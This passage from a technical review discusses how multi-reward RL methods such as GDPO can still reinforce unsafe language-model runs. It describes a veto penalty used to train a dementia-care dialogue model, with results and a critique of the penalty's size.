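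*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) raises a different objection, that GDPO still weights rewards implicitly, so conflicting goals can pull the same policy in opposite directions. In *What Broke & Why*, an account of training runs on one or a few processors, Verma (2026) reports that four variants of GDPO failed to help a search agent. Verma advises making secondary rewards conditional on a correct answer instead of normalising them alongside the correctness reward. This fits NVIDIA's own finding that making a reward conditional shifted priorities more reliably than lowering its weight.

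### Taking danger out of the sum

Under any of these sums, a dangerous run can still earn a positive advantage. In a group of four runs, two might endanger someone, and one of those two might be the only run to finish the task. Under GDPO with equal weights, that run gets −0.87 for the danger and +1.50 for finishing. Its total advantage is +0.63, so training reinforces it.

Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, prevent this with a veto. They trained a language model to talk with simulated dementia patients and had a judge model flag conversations with a serious safety violation, such as giving unsafe permission or coercing a patient who was becoming more distressed. The advantage is

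$$A_i = \begin{cases} A_i^{\text{perf}} & \text{if run } i \text{ has no violation} \\ -\lambda & \text{if it has one} \end{cases}$$

where $A^{\text{perf}}$ combines the other rewards, and $\lambda$ is now a fixed penalty. Good performance elsewhere can't reduce the penalty. It also applies when every run in the group has a violation, a case in which GRPO's advantages would all be zero if the runs were otherwise equal.

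| Training method | Conversations with a violation | Quality of care (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 11.5% | 0.67 |
| GDPO | 7.6% | 0.74 |
| GDPO with veto | 2.8% | 0.72 |
| Full method | 2.1% | 0.82 |

GDPO alone reduced violations by about a third. Adding the veto cut the remaining violations by almost two thirds but slightly lowered quality. The full method raised quality above its level with GDPO alone by also rewarding individual turns of the conversation and by replacing each run's normalised score with its rank within its group.

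Song and colleagues state that a violating run always scores below a clean one. In the full method, this is true only if $\lambda$ is greater than 5, because a clean run that ranks last on all five performance rewards scores −5.

The veto also gives every violation the same penalty. Unsafe advice that might cause a bruise and unsafe advice that might kill the patient both get $-\lambda$, as does a conversation with several violations. A developer with reliable severity labels could use a larger $\lambda$ for worse violations, as long as even the mildest violation still scored below every clean run.
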